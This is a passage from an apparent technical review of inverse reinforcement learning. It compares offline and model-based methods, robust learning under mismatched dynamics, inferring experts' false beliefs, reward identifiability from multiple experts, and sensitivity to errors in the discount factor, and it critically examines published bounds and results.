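Better data coverage helped, as the theory predicts. With a single expert trajectory and medium-expert data, offline ML-IRL scored 10,812 on Half-Cheetah, compared with 2,799 for behaviour cloning. However, part of the advantage comes from the additional transitions, because behaviour cloning and ValueDICE used only the demonstrations.

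Zeng and colleagues also used a reward learned with medium-expert data to label the transitions in another dataset, then trained a policy on those labels. The policy performed about as well as one trained by running offline ML-IRL directly on that dataset. This shows that the reward transfers between datasets, but both datasets had the same physics, so transfer between environments was not tested.

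### CLARE puts the caution into the reward

*CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also plans inside a learned model, but builds caution into the reward instead of adding a separate penalty. Each update raises the reward on expert data and lowers it on simulated data. Where the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, CLARE cancels the contribution of the expert's state-action pairs and spreads their weight evenly over all recorded pairs with uncertainty below the threshold, including those from weaker agents.

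Yue and colleagues bound how far the learned policy falls short of the expert in the real environment. One term in the bound is 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average model error along the learned policy's simulated trajectories. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 198. The shortfall cannot exceed 2 on their scale, so the bound is uninformative once the average error reaches about 1%.

With 5,000 expert and 5,000 medium transitions, CLARE scored 4,889 on Half-Cheetah, compared with 2,958 for IQ-Learn and 2,375 for behaviour cloning. A baseline that used a conservative offline reinforcement learning method inside maximum entropy IRL scored below 30 on all four tasks. That baseline is similar in design to offline ML-IRL, so each paper reports poor results for a method similar to the other's.

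Zeng and colleagues attribute CLARE's low scores in their tests to imitation of the medium-quality data, which greatly outnumbered the demonstrations. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the medium Half-Cheetah data scored 4,668 in Yue's study, and a good imitation of them would have scored far higher than CLARE's 841. Baseline scores also differed between the studies. With 10,000 expert transitions, behaviour cloning scored 242 on Half-Cheetah in Yue's study and 4,936 in Zeng's. Differences in data selection and tuning may matter as much as the type of penalty.

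### Learning the model on a real robot

When a new reward leads the learner to states that a fixed dataset doesn't cover, the data cannot be used to correct the model's predictions there. Some recent methods therefore keep collecting data. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) uses a learned world model while the robot is acting to plan recoveries from the robot's mistakes.

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) presents MPAIL2, a method that learns a reward, a transition model and a policy together on real robot arms. The demonstrations it receives don't include actions. An encoder compresses each observation into a short vector, and the transition model predicts the next vector. The reward network scores pairs of successive vectors, and training raises its scores on demonstrations and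 lowers them on the robot's stored experience. Before each move, the robot uses the transition model to plan with model predictive path integral control, which Ghanem's group also used.

The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs. The "best" columns use the most successful saved version of each policy, which the researchers picked after testing.

| Task | MPAIL2, best | MPAIL2, final | Without the planner, best | Behaviour cloning, best |
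|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 100% | 62% | 64% | 94% |
| Pick and place | 82% | 68% | 16% | 12% |
| Put a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 4% | 34% |

Learning pick-and-place took under 40 minutes, including resets and training. Two baselines never succeeded with the same amount of interaction: reinforcement learning with a hand-designed reward and recorded actions, and adversarial IRL without a transition model. The second failure supports Han and colleagues' view that the model is essential for learning this quickly. But the drop from 100% to 62% on block pushing shows that training was still unstable, and a user without a way to measure success would not know which version to keep.

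## When the assumed dynamics are wrong or change

More data reduces the errors in a learned transition model, but it will not help if the expert's environment differed from the learner's, if the expert misunderstood the environment, or if the environment changes after training. In each case, an analyst with a perfectly accurate model of one environment can still infer the wrong reward, or apply the reward in an environment where it no longer works.

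### Copying the expert's bad luck

Suppose the expert from the two-action example acts in the usual world, where action a reaches state 1 with probability 0.8, but the learner has better equipment, so its action a always reaches state 1. The expert picks action a 75% of the time and so reaches state 1 with probability 0.6. A learner that matches this probability picks action a only 60% of the time, which implies a reward gap of ln 1.5 = 0.41 instead of the correct 1.37. With the correct reward, it would pick action a about 80% of the time.

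An analyst who knows the expert's transition probabilities can avoid this by using them to infer the reward, then using the learner's probabilities to plan with that reward. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2021), by Viano, Huang and colleagues, studies the harder case in which the learner has access only to its own environment and the expert's state visits. In this setting, the true reward depends only on the state, because the value of an action depends on the dynamics.

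They compare this learner with one that received its demonstrations from an expert in the learner's own environment. The difference in true return between the two is at most

γRd / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest absolute reward. The distance d between the two transition models is the sum of the absolute differences in next-state probabilities, for the state-action pair where that sum is largest. It ranges from 0 to 2.

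If the reward depends only on the state, a learner that matches the expert's visits exactly also earns the expert's return, so its loss, which the bound limits, is the difference between the best possible returns in the two environments. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 90d. No two returns can differ by more than 20, so the bound is informative only when d is below about 0.22. With γ = 0.99, d must be below about 0.02.

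Viano and colleagues call their bound tight and support this with an example much like the one above, in which a single risky action decides whether the agent ends up in a good state or a bad one forever. The loss in that example is γd/(1 − γ), which is smaller than the bound by a factor of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so the example doesn't show that the bound is tight. A slightly different example does support the claim. In it, the expert risks moving from the good state to the bad one at every step, the learner faces no such risk, and the loss approaches the bound as the expert's risk gets smaller.

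Exact matching is sometimes impossible. If the expert always reaches state 1 but the learner's action a reaches it only 80% of the time, no policy can reproduce the expert's visits. Viano and colleagues test whether a matching policy exists by comparing the ranks of two matrices. As printed, the test checks only that a set of linear equations has a solution. Here, choosing action a with "probability" 1.25 and action b with −0.25 solves the equations, so the test passes even though no real policy can match the expert.

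### Training against an opponent

Their robust algorithm adds an opponent to the learner's environment. At each step, the opponent takes control with probability 1 − α and picks the action that is worst for the learner. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The program computes how often the learner and the opponent together visit each state.
2. It raises the reward of states that the expert visits more often than they do, and lowers the reward of the others.
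3. It solves the game between the two for the new reward.

After training, the program keeps the learner's policy and discards the opponent. In the example with the single risky action, an opponent that interferes as often as the expert's action failed accounts for all of the expert's failures, so the learner no longer has to imitate them and the loss falls to zero. In general, though, the proven bound for the robust method is looser than the standard method's, with an additional term of 2R(1 − α)/(1 − γ)², so the case for using the robust method depends mostly on experiments.

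Viano and colleagues compared the standard and robust methods on four grid worlds and a version of Objectworld, where they used a neural reward trained with DeepIRL. The probability that a move landed the agent in a random cell instead of the intended one ranged from 0 to 0.2 for the expert and from 0 to 0.1 for the learner. As the expert's environment became noisier, the standard method's return fell steadily, while the robust method's return stayed closer to what an agent with the true reward could achieve. A robust version of relative entropy IRL also did better than the original on a continuous grid.

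When the expert's environment had little noise, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one. This is expected because an opponent can only make the learner's environment harsher. The method is most useful when the expert's conditions were worse than the learner's.

The choice of α is also a problem. The main plots use whichever of four values performed best under the true reward, which a real user would not know. Setting 1 − α too low brings back the steady decline, while setting it too high slightly reduces performance. Viano and colleagues suggest setting 1 − α to about d/2, based on a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics. On one of the grid worlds, the best values of 1 − α were 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1 for the three levels of learner noise, which follows this rule for the noisiest expert. With the neural reward, the best value was 0.1 each time.

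### Experts with false beliefs

Now suppose the expert and the learner share an environment in which action a reaches state 1 with probability 0.8, but the expert believes it always does. The expert's choices depend on this belief, so the true reward gap is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. An analyst who uses the real probability mistakes the expert's overconfidence for a stronger preference and infers a gap of 1.37, which is 25% too large.

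A false belief can also reverse the inferred preference. Suppose the expert believes that a leads to state 2 and b to state 1, when the reverse is true. If the expert picks a 75% of the time, the expert prefers state 2, but the analyst would conclude that the expert prefers state 1.

The recorded next states cannot correct this, because they show what happened, not what the expert expected. In its experiments, SERD could use them to learn about the expert's beliefs only under the assumption that those beliefs were accurate. Without that assumption, behaviour alone provides far too little information to infer all the unknowns. With 10 states and 4 actions, a policy has 30 free parameters, while beliefs about transitions have 360, not counting the reward.

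Rawat and Rust point out that methods without an explicit transition model make the same assumption, although it is harder to see. AIRL, IQ-Learn and GLADIUS all use next states from the real environment, so they assume the expert anticipated those states correctly on average.

Beliefs are easier to infer when the analyst knows what the expert wants. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025). A server plausibly wants to win the game, so the researchers set the reward to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With some further restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then infer from the serve directions how players think each direction affects their chances of winning. Anderson and colleagues attribute the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs.

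This reading also assumes that the players choose well given what they believe. Rawat and Rust note that relatively little work addresses how to tell false beliefs apart from an inability to optimise.

### Learning beliefs first and rewards second

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, first use tasks with known rewards to learn how a person thinks the environment works. They then use those beliefs to infer the person's reward on a new task.

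The first stage trains a separate soft Q-function for each known task and one transition model that all the tasks share. The loss combines the negative log-probability of the person's recorded actions with the squared error in the soft Bellman equation, computed with the believed transitions instead of the real ones. Reddy and colleagues call this inverse soft Q-learning, a name IQ-Learn later used for a different method.

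A single known task is usually not enough to infer what a person believes about the dynamics. If someone is walking to a known target, a model in which every action leads straight to the target can explain anything they do. Several tasks with different targets rule out that model, because the same action cannot lead straight to all of them. The researchers can also restrict the beliefs to confusions between actions, such as expecting one button to have the real effect of another. This restriction helped when the person's beliefs were close to the truth.

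On a simulated grid world, maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn a misguided user's reward when it assumed the real transitions. It recovered the reward accurately when it used the beliefs from the first stage. A variant of SERD that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. In principle, Reddy and colleagues' algorithm can also work without known rewards, but they found that this usually made the correct beliefs too hard to learn.

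They also tested the first stage on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The algorithm fitted seven physics settings, such as engine power and game speed, to each player's actions at known landing sites. The fitted game ran more slowly than the real one, as though players underestimated how quickly the craft would move.

The program then helped the players without being told where they wanted to land. For each key press, it predicted the result under the physics the player believed in, then chose the action whose real result would be closest to that prediction. Players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Their average agreement that "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

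These results show that the fitted model is useful, but not that it describes what the players believed. Someone who understands the physics but reacts slowly might also play as if the game were slower. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which could help players whatever they believed. The study also tested whether the method can recover an unknown reward only with simulated users, not with people.

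### What a second environment reveals

Even when an expert's beliefs are accurate, its behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping. If a new toll lowers the reward of one road by a known amount and the transitions stay the same, every reward that fits the old behaviour predicts the same new behaviour, because the shaping terms still cancel. But if the transitions change, rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour, so the analyst needs more information.

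Cao and colleagues show that a second expert can supply the missing information, provided the two experts have the same reward but act under different transition probabilities or discount factors. In the two-door example, the left room has a reward of 2 and the right room has none. An expert with γ = 0.9 goes left 86% of the time (log-odds of 1.8), while an expert with γ = 0.5 goes left 73% of the time (log-odds of 1.0).

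Let x be the left door's advantage in immediate reward and y its room's advantage. The first expert's choices give x + 0.9y = 1.8, and the second's give x + 0.5y = 1.0. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 2, so the preference is entirely for the room. One expert's choices alone would not have determined x and y.

In larger problems, each expert's policy gives the reward as a function of that expert's unknown soft values. Setting the two experts' expressions for the reward equal gives |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknown values. The reward can be determined only up to a constant, because adding one never changes behaviour. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves that the experts determine the reward up to that constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1. An analyst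 who knows the transition models can check the rank before collecting any demonstrations.

If the experts differ only in their discount factors, the condition becomes the one Kang gave for AIRL under random transitions. The choice between a safe option and an even gamble also violates this condition. No second discount factor would reveal which outcome of the gamble the expert prefers, but a second environment with different odds could.

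Observing an expert with a deadline can serve the same purpose as observing one with a second discount factor. If the expert in the two-door example knew that the episode would end at the doors, it would pick each door half the time, showing that it did not care about the doors themselves. Cao and colleagues prove that one expert with a fixed deadline can be enough to identify the reward, provided that the reward stays the same over time, the analyst knows the reward at the end, and the expert's actions lead to sufficiently varied patterns of visits. The reward still can't be identified in the chessboard example from the discussion of AIRL, because the agent alternates between white and black squares however long it has.

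### Where more experts don't help

Some parts of a reward cannot be identified, however many experts the analyst observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem with an exogenous variable, whose next value depends only on its current one, as with the weather for a driver. A driver may enjoy every trip less in the rain, but if the dislike is the same for all routes, it never affects a choice. Failing to identify this dislike is harmless if the driver still can't control the weather in the new environment, but it would matter if the driver could choose between a rainy city and a dry one.

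Users therefore often don't need to identify the reward completely. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which data from two experts are enough to train an optimal agent in a third environment, even though the reward remains uncertain. Restricting the reward to a small set of features also helps, because it leaves fewer unknowns.

These conditions assume that policies and transition models are known exactly, but in practice they are estimated from limited data. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the inputs must not cause large errors in the solution. In the door example, 40,000 recorded choices from each expert still leave a typical error of about 0.02 in the difference between their log-odds. The rank condition is satisfied by discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and also by 0.90 and 0.89. With the first pair, dividing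 by 0.4 turns the 0.02 into an error of 0.05 in the room's reward. With the second, dividing by 0.01 turns it into an error of 2, as large as the reward itself.

The shared-reward requirement may be harder to meet than it looks in the mathematics. Two people who differ in patience, or who live in different cities, probably differ in their tastes as well. Assuming a shared reward would then mean attributing their differences in taste to their environments.

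### Small errors in the discount factor

So far the analyst has known each expert's discount factor. Suppose the analyst instead assumes γ = 0.98 for an expert whose true discount factor is 0.99, and who chooses between a known reward now and a goal 100 steps away. The expert weights the goal at 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of its full reward, while the analyst weights it at only 13%. To explain the same choices, the analyst must make the goal's reward 2.8 times as large. If the goal later moves closer, an agent trained on this reward will give up far too much immediate reward to reach it.

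An error in the transition model can have the same effect. An analyst who wrongly assumes a 1% chance of failure at every step gives the goal 37% of the weight it should have, and so infers a reward 2.7 times too large.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have proved general theorems showing that, however small the error in the assumed discount factor or transition model, the inferred reward is badly wrong for some true rewards. This happens because the expert's reward can contain any amount of potential shaping without affecting the expert's choices. The shaping terms cancel under the true discount factor and transitions, but under slightly different ones they leave a remainder that grows with the size of the shaping.

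These are worst-case results, and the damage is often much smaller. In the door example, if the analyst knows that the doors carry no reward and assumes γ = 0.91 instead of 0.9, the inferred reward for the left room is 1.98 instead of 2. The risk is greatest when rewards arrive after long delays or when large positive and negative rewards nearly cancel.

Predictions about changed conditions can still be accurate. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study by Todd and Wolpin, whose model, fitted only to the control group of a field experiment, accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. They also cite Zhuang and colleagues (2024), who found that a neural reward learned from human drivers guided a self-driving policy well in situations missing from its training. But new traffic situations are a milder test than new physics, and Rawat and Rust warn that a car whose reward mixes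 preferences with city traffic patterns may drive well in the city and fail in the countryside.
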